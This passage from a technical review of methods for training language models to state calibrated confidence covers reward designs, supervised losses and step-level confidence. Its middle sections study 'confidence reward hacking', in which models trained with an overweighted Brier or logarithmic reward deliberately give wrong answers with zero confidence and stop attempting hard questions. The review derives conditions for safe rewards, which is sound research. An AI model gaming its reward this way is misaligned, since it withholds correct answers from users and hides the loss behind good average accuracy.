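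The benefit also depends on the starting model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.38 after correctness training and 0.09 after RLCR. The difference was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, which had an ECE of 0.36 after correctness training and 0.23 after RLCR. AUROC was 0.58 for both models.

The reward accounts for most of the improvement, and the written analysis for a smaller part. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its responses from 249 tokens to 113. Telling the correctness-trained model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

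### Mathematics and the supervised warm-up

On math problems, the analyses from RLCR were generic and seldom referred to particular steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues therefore tried a short phase of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They took 500 solutions by the base model, had the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 write a step-by-step check of each, and trained the base model to reproduce the solution followed by the check. The examples contained no confidence numbers, so the model still had to learn those through reinforcement learning.

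| Method | Mathematics: accuracy / AUROC / ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy / AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 72.9% / 0.47 / 0.26 | 52.5% / 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 72.9% / 0.78 / 0.10 | 52.5% / 0.55 / 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% / 0.67 / 0.10 | 50.9% / 0.60 / 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% / 0.78 / 0.08 | 43.8% / 0.66 / 0.18 |

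Without the warm-up, RLCR has the same ECE as the classifier but a much lower AUROC. The warm-up raises its AUROC to 0.78, which matches the classifier's. By imitating a better reviewer, the model apparently learned something about checking mathematics that it did not learn from the reward alone.

The warm-up also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, from 50.9% to 43.8%. Most of the drop came from a formatting error. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, presumably because the right answer had always been a number during training. Adding a line to the prompt telling the model not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%, but it also lowered AUROC on these tasks from 0.66 to 0.62 and raised ECE from 0.18 to 0.21. Part of the warm-up's apparent benefit on unfamiliar tasks may therefore have come from recognizing absurd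 answers, such as a random number in reply to a trivia question.

A comparison by another team, *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is less favourable to RLCR. It reports that on Big-Math, the collection Damani and colleagues took their problems from, RLCR's confidences are mostly high and almost never very low, so the model is overconfident overall. RLCR had a better ECE than the paper's own method, but only on the kind of task used in training.

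### When a wrong answer pays better

RLCR's two terms have equal weight, and the theorem depends on this. Suppose a developer finds the model still overconfident and doubles the Brier term. An honest answer then has an expected reward of

$$p-2p(1-p)=2p^2-p,$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0. The model therefore does better to give up on every question that it would get right less than half the time. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking.

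The table compares the expected reward for an honest answer under several reward functions. Brier-2 uses the doubled Brier term, and Log-1 adds the logarithmic score to the correctness reward with a weight of 1. Under each function, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

| Reward | $p=0.3$ | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.9$ | Giving up pays better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | never |
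| RLCR (Brier-1) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | never |
| Brier-2 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | $p<0.5$ |
| Log-1 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 | $p<0.65$ |
| Brier score without a correctness term | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | $p<1$ |

When Damani and colleagues continued training a correctness-trained model with the Brier score as the only reward, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% when they applied this training only to the analysis and the confidence, much as *Rewarding Doubt* does. ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The researchers suspect that a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point for learning confidence.

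They also tested the logarithmic version on an artificial task, in which the model sees up to five random draws and has to predict the next. The model could abstain by giving an invalid answer, and with the logarithmic version it soon did so nearly every time, with zero confidence. With the Brier version, it kept predicting and was right 34% of the time.

On HotpotQA, they saw no sign that the logarithmic reward made the model give up, since accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for RLCR. However, every test question came with both relevant paragraphs. Giving up would show most clearly on questions with missing evidence, so average accuracy on questions the model can usually answer is a weak test for it.

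### The conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe in general. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one, both with continuous derivatives. The reward never favours dishonest confidence or a deliberately worse answer if and only if three conditions hold:

1. $\dfrac{f'(q)}{q-1}=\dfrac{g'(q)}{q}$ for every $q$ between 0 and 1.
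2. This common value is never positive.
3. As $q$ approaches 0, the reward for a right answer is at least as high as the reward for a wrong one: $f(0)\ge g(0)$.

The first two conditions make honest confidence optimal. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $pf(q)+(1-p)g(q)$. This can peak at $q=p$ only if its slope there is zero, so $pf'(p)+(1-p)g'(p)=0$, which rearranges to the first condition. The second condition makes that point a maximum and also means that more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. If the common value is always negative, honest confidence is the only optimum.

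The third condition protects accuracy. With honest confidence, the expected reward is $W(p)=pf(p)+(1-p)g(p)$. The terms containing $f'$ and $g'$ cancel in its derivative because of the first condition, leaving

$$W'(p)=f(p)-g(p).$$

Becoming more likely to be right therefore raises a model's expected reward as long as a right answer receives at least as much reward as a wrong one stated with the same confidence. The difference between these rewards is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check the condition there.

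If the Brier term has weight $k$, then $f(0)=1-k$ and $g(0)=0$, so the reward is safe only for $k\le1$. RLCR uses $k=1$, the largest safe weight. A developer can safely lower the weight, but any increase would reward the model for deliberately answering some questions wrong.

The logarithmic score can encourage wrong answers, however small its weight, if confidence can come arbitrarily close to 0. A small enough weight combined with a lower limit on confidence prevents this. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of about 0.005.

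Safe rewards can differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Under RLCR, stating a confidence 0.15 too high or 0.15 too low lowers the expected reward by the same 0.0225. Another safe reward in the study gives $q$ for a right answer and $q+\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. If the true probability is 0.8, stating 0.95 lowers the expected reward by 0.127, while stating 0.65 lowers it by 0.038. Across most of the models and datasets, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily produced less overconfident models. A developer can therefore lower a model's confidence by changing the shape of the reward, without the danger of a heavier Brier term.

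### Models that gave up

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets, and two other small models on some of them. Tan and colleagues made their own version of HotpotQA-Modified by removing two source texts at random, so some questions are missing evidence required to answer them. DeepMath and BigMath are datasets of mathematics problems. The table gives the Qwen2.5 model's accuracy after training, by question difficulty.

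| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy / medium / hard | DeepMath: easy / medium / hard | BigMath: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.63 / 0.43 / 0.21 | 0.53 / 0.39 / 0.42 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.32 |
| RLCR (Brier-1) | 0.63 / 0.42 / 0.20 | 0.51 / 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.31 |
| Brier-2 | 0.53 / 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Log-1 | 0.20 / 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.70 / 0.27 |

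On HotpotQA-Modified, the damage is largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Under Brier-2, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Log-1 did more harm at every level, which also fits the theory, because giving up gains at most 0.125 per question over an honest answer under Brier-2 but as much as 0.31 under Log-1.

Towards the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might prefer that to a bad guess. But a model that gives up whenever its chance of being right is below 50% also withholds answers that would be right 40% of the time, and during training it stops practising the questions on which it most needs to improve. Average accuracy can rise even as the model stops attempting hard questions, so developers who train with such a reward should measure accuracy separately by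 difficulty.

DeepMath and BigMath fit the theory less neatly. On DeepMath the model gave up on everything, even though a problem it could solve nine times out of ten would have earned 0.72 under Brier-2. A likely reason is that most problems were below the threshold when training began, so the model learned to give up on all of them, which left no right answers to reinforce. On BigMath, Brier-2 had almost no effect even on hard problems, where the average success rate of 32% is well below 0.5. Perhaps the model never learned to give up because doing so would have lost so much reward on the easy problems. Plain HotpotQA was similarly unaffected, with an accuracy of about 65% under all these rewards. Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking occurs. The condition $f(0)\ge g(0)$ removes the incentive, but a reward that violates it will not always cause visible harm.

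A safe reward does not guarantee full accuracy either. The reward with $q+\ln(1-q)$ for wrong answers meets all the conditions, but the model trained with it solved only 33% of the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% after training on correctness alone. That reward gives even less incentive than RLCR to improve on hard questions, about half as much when $p$ is small. This might explain the lower accuracy, though the paper does not test it.

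Another way to protect accuracy is to apply the two rewards to different parts of the response. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes DCPO, which applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. The answer then gains nothing directly from being easy to predict, but both rewards still change the same network. DCPO's calibration reward is also not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. It penalizes the absolute distance between the confidence and a target that combines the answer's correctness with the success rate of the group of responses. With equal weights and a success rate of 80%, the target is 0.9 for right answers and 0.4 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right minimizes the expected distance by always stating 0.9.

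These experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how far a frontier model would exploit an unsafe reward. A more capable model might learn sooner which questions are worth abandoning, but it would also have fewer such questions.

All of these rewards score one confidence for a whole answer. The experiment closest to localized uncertainty is in *Rewarding Doubt*, where the model answers questions with several correct answers and states a confidence for each item it lists. Training lowered ECE on this task from 0.53 to 0.08 and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.69. The method works because each item can be checked separately against an answer key. Tests of a program produce only a single verdict, so a model can satisfy RLCR's reward by lowering its confidence in the whole program without locating the fault. Training a model to state a separate confidence for each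 reasoning step or sentence requires judging each one separately, whether the training uses a supervised loss or a reward.

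## Training confidence with a supervised loss, and at each reasoning step

A reward scores a model's stated confidence but doesn't indicate whether a higher or lower number would have scored better. A supervised loss can indicate this, but it needs a target for each answer and a way of reading the model's confidence that the loss can adjust.

### Early choices of target

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions. They split the questions into narrow types, had the model answer 100 of each type, and used the share it got right as the target for all 100. These targets are crude. For example, the correct answer to 10 × 10 could get a low target because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

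After training on addition and subtraction, the model had a Brier score of 0.220 on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. The paper's baseline suggests that always stating the model's accuracy on these questions would have scored about 0.244, so the model's Brier skill score (BSS) was about 0.10. On multiplication and division, its BSS was about −0.06, while using the probability the model assigned to its answer, without any confidence training, gave a BSS of about 0.29. The model also seemed to state only confidence values that had appeared as training targets. Lin, Hilton and Evans considered RL with a proper scoring rule more principled, but supervised training was easier to run through OpenAI's interface.

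Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained confidence on whether each individual answer was correct instead of on a group average. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the untrained methods. A probe on the frozen network beat those methods on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open questions required changing the network itself, which the researchers did by adding small trainable matrices. One version read the confidence from the probabilities of two answer tokens that stood for "no" and "yes". The researchers also penalized the model for drifting from its original predictions. Without that penalty, ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.30 while AUROC barely changed (0.72 to 0.70), so the penalty mainly improved calibration.

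### The Brier score as a fine-tuning loss

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train the written number directly. When the model is about to write its confidence as one of the tokens $0,1,\dots,N$, it assigns a probability $q_i$ to each of them. Token $i$ stands for the confidence $c_i=i/N$. The loss is the Brier score averaged over the tokens, with $y$ again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

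$$L=\sum_i q_i\,(c_i-y)^2.$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected loss from stating $c_i$ is $(c_i-p)^2$ higher than from stating $p$, as with the ordinary Brier score. The expected loss is therefore lowest when all the probability is on the token whose value is closest to $p$. The method needs only one graded answer per question and doesn't require estimating $p$ beforehand.

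Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four GPUs. The averages below cover HotpotQA and four other question sets, and each cell gives the value before and after training.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.59 / 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.38 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 / 0.10 | 0.44 / 0.19 | 0.52 / 0.68 |

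Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the training task, so a proper loss doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. A Llama model trained this way was also slightly better than GPT-4o at distinguishing GPT-4o's correct answers from its incorrect ones, with an average AUROC of 0.63 against 0.59.

For a fixed answer, this loss equals the average penalty that RL with a Brier reward minimizes. RL estimates it from the few numbers the model writes, while Li and colleagues compute it from every number the model could write. This removes sampling noise, but another problem with written numbers remains.

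### Why written confidence collapses to a few values

Before calibration training, reasoning models state their confidence within a very narrow range. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B a set of mathematics questions and sampled ten responses to each question. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even the wrong answers mostly had high confidence.

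RL has trouble widening this range because it learns only from numbers that the model writes. Suppose that 0.3 would be the right confidence for an answer, but the model writes 0.3 only 1% of the time. In a group of eight responses, there is a 92% chance that none contains 0.3, and then nothing reinforces it. Averaging over more samples helps only so much. If the model writes the number $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and $u_i$ is the expected reward for it, the gradient for that number's raw score $\eta_i$ is

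$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where $J$ is the average reward over all the numbers. The factor $\pi_i$ makes the push small for any rare number, however good it would be. The gradient of ConfTuner's loss contains the same factor.

Sampling the confidence also adds to the expected squared error. If the model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.9 the other half for the same answer, its mean confidence is 0.75 and the variance is 0.0225. For any target, the expected squared error is then 0.0225 higher than if the model always wrote 0.75. Training can remove this extra error by making the model always write the same number for that answer. This would be harmless if different answers got different numbers, but in practice training tends to converge on the numbers the model already writes most often.

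Most of the harm from coarse confidence scores comes from giving right and wrong answers the same score. Rounding itself contributes little, since stating confidence in steps of 0.1 moves each score by at most 0.05, which adds at most 0.0025 to the Brier score of a perfectly calibrated forecast.

When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR's reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise during the run, and the model kept using few distinct confidence values. After training, accuracy was 39% lower on the harder MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but mean confidence was only 10% lower. However, AUROC averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model, so the narrow range of confidence values limits what RL can learn but does not prevent all improvement.

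Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before RL. The model answers each question 50 times. As in DCPO's calibration reward, each response's target confidence combines the question's success rate with whether that response was correct, here with equal weight. The training set has the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns to state the target confidence after every response, but to reproduce the reasoning only from correct ones.

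Starting RL from the supervised model improved average AUROC, Brier score and ECE for all five RL methods in the study. For RLCR, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other kinds of question, while AUROC rose to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the other questions. The supervised round alone was not enough, because on the other questions it cut the untrained model's ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

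### CREDO: reading the confidence from two tokens

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, get rid of the written number. In their method, CREDO, the model solves the problem and writes an analysis of what might be wrong. It then reaches a slot reserved for one of two new tokens, $H$ for high and $L$ for low. The confidence is the probability of $H$ relative to $L$, whichever of them the model would go on to write:

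$$c=\frac{\Pr(H)}{\Pr(H)+\Pr(L)}=\sigma(z_H-z_L),$$

where $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the tokens' raw scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A difference of 2 between the scores gives a confidence of 0.88, and a difference of −1 gives 0.27.

Because $c$ varies smoothly with the network's parameters, training can adjust it by ordinary regression. For a target $t$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $z_H-z_L$ is

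$$2(c-t)\,c(1-c).$$

The gradient's sign shows whether the confidence is too high or too low. The confidence can move gradually from 0.95 to 0.3, so the model never has to produce 0.3 by chance. The factor $c(1-c)$ still causes a milder version of the earlier problem. For a wrong answer with a target of 0, the gradient is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.02 at 0.99. A logarithmic loss would not have this factor.

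CREDO uses the same equal mixture as its target, with the success rate taken from eight responses to the question. Mixing makes the target less noisy but biases the confidence towards the question's success rate. Even if a model could identify wrong answers perfectly, it would minimize the loss by reporting about 0.33 for a wrong answer to a question with a 75% success rate. Fan and colleagues derive this bias and accept it. The unmixed target gave lower ECE on code, but worse accuracy and Brier score.

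RL trains the answer at the same time, with a reward for correctness. CREDO also uses the gap between confidence and outcome to weight the responses, so confidently wrong or unexpectedly right answers count more than those whose outcome matched the confidence.

### Results on mathematics and code

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B separately on 9,500 mathematics problems and on 9,500 programming problems. The table gives averages over seven mathematics sets and four code sets, and over three training runs. The comparisons include RLCR and DCPO, which both reward a written confidence.

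| Method | Mathematics: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Code: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.9% / 0.47 / 0.64 | 45.5% / 0.42 / 0.69 |
| Correctness reward | 70.6% / 0.20 / 0.78 | 58.1% / 0.18 / 0.75 |
| RLCR | 68.2% / 0.16 / 0.83 | 55.3% / 0.08 / 0.82 |
| DCPO | 72.2% / 0.22 / 0.85 | 57.6% / 0.15 / 0.78 |
| CREDO | 75.2% / 0.10 / 0.93 | 60.0% / 0.06 / 0.85 |

On code, results differ greatly between the test sets, which the average doesn't show. The skill scores below are estimated from each method's average Brier score and accuracy.

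| Code set | CREDO: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | BSS: correctness reward | BSS: RLCR | BSS: DCPO | BSS: CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder test (500 problems) | 51% / 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (279) | 56% / 0.07 / 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (131) | 45% / 0.08 / 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| HumanEval+ (163) | 88% / 0.06 / 0.74 | −0.50 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

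On the three harder sets, CREDO's skill is high for a model judging its own programs. On HumanEval+ it does no better than always stating the base rate, although its ECE looks as good as on the harder sets. The model gets 88% of the HumanEval+ problems right, so there is little uncertainty to explain. CREDO's Brier score also varied a lot between training runs.

The ranking could help a user select programs that are more likely to be correct. The half of the programs with the highest confidence were 88.5% correct, compared with 60% overall. CREDO also offers 932 confidence thresholds on code, while the trained methods that write their confidence as a number offer between 10 and 17. DCPO gives its highest number to half of the programs, so no threshold can select a smaller group.

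Part of this comes from the new way of reading confidence. Fan and colleagues also took the models that write their confidence as a number and replaced that number with the average implied by the probabilities of its digits. On code, this raised DCPO's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85, the same as CREDO's, and even the model trained only on correctness reached 0.83. Much of the ranking information was therefore already in the digit probabilities and was lost when a single number was sampled. The models' ECE stayed at about 0.15. Platt scaling might have corrected most of that, but the comparison has no scaled baselines. On mathematics, the digit averages reached an AUROC of only 0.86, well below CREDO's 0.93.

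Other variants, each tested in a single training run, help separate the causes. Keeping the two tokens but training them through a reward raised ECE on code from 0.05 to 0.19. Keeping the regression but applying it to the digit average gave an ECE of 0.18, so a smooth reading alone isn't enough. A separate classifier attached to the correctness-trained model did fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.90 on mathematics and 0.83 on code, against 0.93 and 0.87 for CREDO in the same run. The classifier takes the least compute of the alternatives and doesn't change the model's answers.

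The accuracy gain seems to come from the weighting of surprising results. Without this weighting, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 57.2% on code and from 75.3% to 72.1% on mathematics. Adding it to RLCR helped less, and adding it to DCPO either barely changed accuracy or lowered it.

Calibration transfers only partly between subjects. A CREDO model trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.14 on code, better than RLCR's 0.23 but twice that of the model trained on code. All the code sets consist of self-contained problems, so the experiment doesn't test calibration on repository code. Like RLCR, CREDO gives only one confidence for the whole program, which doesn't help to find the faulty line.

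Fan and colleagues attribute the collapse to expressing confidence as a written number, while CalibSFT shows that much of the collapse comes from the range of numbers the model uses before RL. Both explanations can be true. Nobody has yet compared the two remedies directly. CalibSFT has the practical advantage of keeping confidence as ordinary text.

### Two different probabilities at a reasoning step

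Confidence at a reasoning step can mean the probability that the step is right or the probability that the final answer will be right. These can differ widely. Suppose a model has correctly set up an equation and needs ten more steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success. The current step is right, but the final answer has only a $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ chance of being right. Conversely, a model may make an arithmetic error that it nearly always corrects later, so the final answer is still likely to be right even though the step is wrong.

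Finding a mistake requires the probability that a given step is right, while deciding whether to stop, continue or start again requires the probability that the final answer is right. The three methods below all depend on labels from answer keys, which cover only the final answer, so none of them directly trains an estimate of whether a single step is right.

### Forcing an answer partway through

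Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, estimate confidence at several points along a chain of reasoning. Their method, RLCM, cuts the chain at a chosen point $b$, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and makes the model answer immediately. It repeats this $K$ times, and the share of correct answers, $Y_b$, is the label for that point. A small probe learns to predict $Y_b$ from the model's final-layer activations at $b$, and its prediction is the confidence $C_b$.

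This estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct if the model stops now, which is the right quantity for deciding when to stop. Early in a long solution, that chance can be low even when the model would probably succeed if it continued.

The method then rewards the model for reasoning in which the probe separates good stopping points from bad ones. It puts the points with $Y_b\ge\tfrac12$ in one set, $B^+$, and the rest in another, $B^-$. The margin reward is the difference between the two average confidences:

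$$R_{\text{margin}}=\frac{1}{|B^+|}\sum_{b\in B^+}C_b-\frac{1}{|B^-|}\sum_{b\in B^-}C_b.$$

If one of the sets is empty, its average counts as zero. Suppose the right-answer rates at four points are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and the probe's confidences are 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The margin is then $0.80-0.35=0.45$. The total reward is 1 or −1 for the final answer, plus a fraction of the margin (a tenth in the comparison of reward designs).

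This reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it would be highest if the confidence were 1 at every point with $Y_b\ge\tfrac12$ and 0 elsewhere. The probe's own training, which uses a logarithmic loss and doesn't depend on the reward, keeps its confidence calibrated. The margin changes the language model so that its activations better distinguish the two kinds of point.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mainly on mathematics. The fairest comparison is with the same model trained for correctness alone and read with the same kind of probe:

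| Test set | Correctness reward: accuracy / ECE | RLCM: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics sets | 62.1% / 0.13 | 61.8% / 0.09 |
| LiveCodeBench | 38.0% / 0.13 | 38.9% / 0.05 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 47.6% / 0.11 | 47.9% / 0.10 |

The improvement on code is notable because the training subject was not code. On the mathematics sets, RLCM also had the lowest ECE at nearly every reasoning length the researchers tested, so its advantage holds partway through the chain as well as at the end. It is still underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones. Underconfidence accounted for all of its calibration error on MATH-500 (0.13), and overconfidence for nearly all of it on the 2025 AIME competition (0.12).

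The main results don't include AUROC, so they don't show how well the confidence separates good stopping points from bad ones. Voting provides some indirect evidence. When the model answered a question several times, weighting each answer by its confidence raised accuracy from 73.3% with a simple majority vote to 74.8%. For the correctness-trained model, weighting raised accuracy only from 71.9% to 72.3%.

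Supervising intermediate points appears to improve calibration more than the margin does. On the 2024 AIME problems, ECE was 0.22 with a Brier penalty on the final confidence alone, 0.06 with Brier penalties along the chain, and 0.06 with the margin. On the 2025 problems, the three values were 0.32, 0.17 and 0.12. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between the last two designs is uncertain.

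### A marker for doubtful reasoning

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, train a model to write the marker `<uncertain>` while it is still reasoning. Another program can then look up information before the model commits to an answer. The reward for a right answer is 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer is −2 without the marker and 0 with it.

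The paper describes the marker as a sign of a risky reasoning state, and explicitly not as an estimate of whether the final answer is right, but the reward seems to train it as such an estimate. If the final answer has probability $p$ of being right, omitting the marker gives an expected reward of $5p-2(1-p)=7p-2$, and including it gives $3.5p$. Including it gives the higher expected reward when $p$ is below $4/7$, or about 57%. The reward penalizes using the marker more than twice, but does not depend on where it appears. The training therefore teaches a yes-or-no judgement about the final answer, and any skill at marking the right place must come from the model's existing behaviour.

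The first marker appeared at all stages of the responses. Across six factual question sets, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but part of that gain may come from formatting, because the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%. In a separate test, a probe on the activations around the marker helped decide when to look something up. The combined system caught 88% of the wrong answers, up from 15%, and 83% of the cases it flagged were wrong. The 83% is less impressive if the test questions were as hard as the six sets, where flagging every answer would be right about 71% of the time. The study doesn't test whether the reasoning next to a marker contains the mistake.

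### A confidence for the reasoning as a whole

In *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the model writes two numbers, its confidence in the answer ($c_a$) and its confidence that the reasoning is correct ($c_r$). Because $c_r$ covers the entire solution, it doesn't show which step is doubtful. The reward is RLCR's minus a further penalty of $\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a-c_r)^2$ for a right answer or $\lambda_{\text{neg}}c_r^2$ for a wrong one.

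No label for the reasoning enters this reward, which has consequences for what $c_r$ can mean. With both weights equal to $\lambda$, and a probability $p$ that the answer is right, the expected reward is highest at

$$c_a=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)},\qquad c_r=p\,c_a.$$

At $p=0.6$ and $\lambda=1$, the best confidence values are 0.48 for the answer and 0.29 for the reasoning. The reward thus favours underconfidence in the answer, though only slightly when $\lambda$ is small. The best reasoning confidence also depends only on the chance that the final answer is right, so a model would get no credit for recognizing that it had reached a right answer by faulty reasoning.

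The results are still somewhat better than RLCR's. For Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics, AUROC on mathematics was 0.83, against 0.76 for RLCR, with about the same accuracy. On six sets of other questions, ECE was 0.17 against 0.22 and AUROC was 0.69 against 0.66. With Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on those sets fell from 0.20 to 0.16 but AUROC stayed at 0.54, so the change for that model was mostly in its overall level of confidence. The penalty on wrong answers produced the lower ECE. In theory, that penalty alone should only push $c_r$ to zero and leave $c_a$ unchanged. Perhaps the model tends to write two similar numbers, so lowering one lowers the other.

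Lee and Lee also report that confidence in the reasoning became better calibrated. They used another language model to judge whether the reasoning was correct, and acknowledge that this judge makes mistakes.

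## Confidence for each sentence of a long answer: LoVeC

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a model to write a confidence score after every sentence of a long factual answer. They compare supervised fine-tuning with two kinds of reinforcement learning, all starting from the same model.

### What the model writes

Each score is a whole number from 0 to 10, representing a confidence from 0 to 1. When asked about stiff person syndrome, a rare autoimmune disorder, one trained model gave 8 to a correct description of the symptoms. It gave 4 to the false statement that a lack of dopamine causes the disorder and 2 to the false statement that antibiotics treat it.

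The model did worse in another of the paper's examples, an answer about *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case on expert testimony. It gave 8 to the false claim that a panel of scientific advisers now evaluates such evidence, then 10 to the correct statement that the trial judge does this.

A fact-checking model checks each sentence against retrieved evidence and also rates it from 0 to 10. The ratings allow partial credit, so an example sentence in the fact-checking prompt that says Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity gets a 6 because its other details are correct. A confidence score of 6 therefore predicts a rating, which is not quite the same as a 60% chance that the sentence is true. Because partial ratings vary less than right-or-wrong labels, the Brier scores below look better than those in earlier sections.

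Zhang and colleagues use two tests. In free-form tagging, the model writes its own answer and scores each sentence as it goes. People would use the model this way, but it could do well by writing sentences that are easy to judge. In iterative tagging, the untrained model has already written the answer and the trained model only adds a score to each sentence in turn, so every method rates the same text.

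### The training

The training questions come from WildHallu, a collection of 7,919 people, places and other topics that users had asked chatbots about. The evidence for each topic is its top ten Google results. Every model first trains for one epoch (a full pass through the data) with supervision on answers whose scores are the fact-checker's ratings. It then trains for a second epoch with SFT, GRPO or DPO.

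GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is an on-policy method, which means that the model learns from answers it writes during training. For an answer with $n$ sentences, let $c_i$ be the confidence in sentence $i$ and $f_i$ its rating, both divided by 10. The main reward is a logarithmic score averaged over the sentences:

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{f_i\ln c_i+(1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

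In the published code, $\lambda$ is 10, $R_{\max}$ is about 6.9, and the confidence can't come closer than one millionth to 0 or 1. Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first has a rating of 10 and a score of 9, which earns 9.85. The second is mostly false, with a rating of 2:

| Score for the second sentence | Reward for that sentence | Reward for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.28 | 9.56 |
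| 8 | 8.07 | 8.96 |
| 10 | −6.00 | 1.92 |

Raising the score from 2 to 8 lowers the answer's reward by only 0.6, but raising it from 8 to 10 lowers the reward by another 7. If a sentence is either wholly true or wholly false, a 10 is better than a 9 only when the sentence has more than about a 99% chance of being true.

The code also raises each sentence's reward to the power 1.5, so the reward is no longer strictly proper. The distortion is small. For a true-or-false sentence with an 80% chance of being true, the best confidence becomes 0.82 instead of 0.8, and the model can only write multiples of 0.1 anyway.

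GRPO, like RLCR's training, reinforces answers with above-average rewards. Each answer gets one reward, so a badly scored sentence is still reinforced if the rest of the answer scores well. GRPO also needs new ratings throughout training. Getting them from GPT-4o would have cost too much, so a frozen copy of the model itself checks the facts.

DPO (direct preference optimization) works off-policy, on pairs of answers prepared in advance. The untrained model writes an answer and GPT-4o rates its sentences. The preferred version, $y_w$, has those ratings as its scores. The rejected version, $y_l$, has the same sentences, each with a random wrong score. The loss for a pair is

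$$L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right),$$

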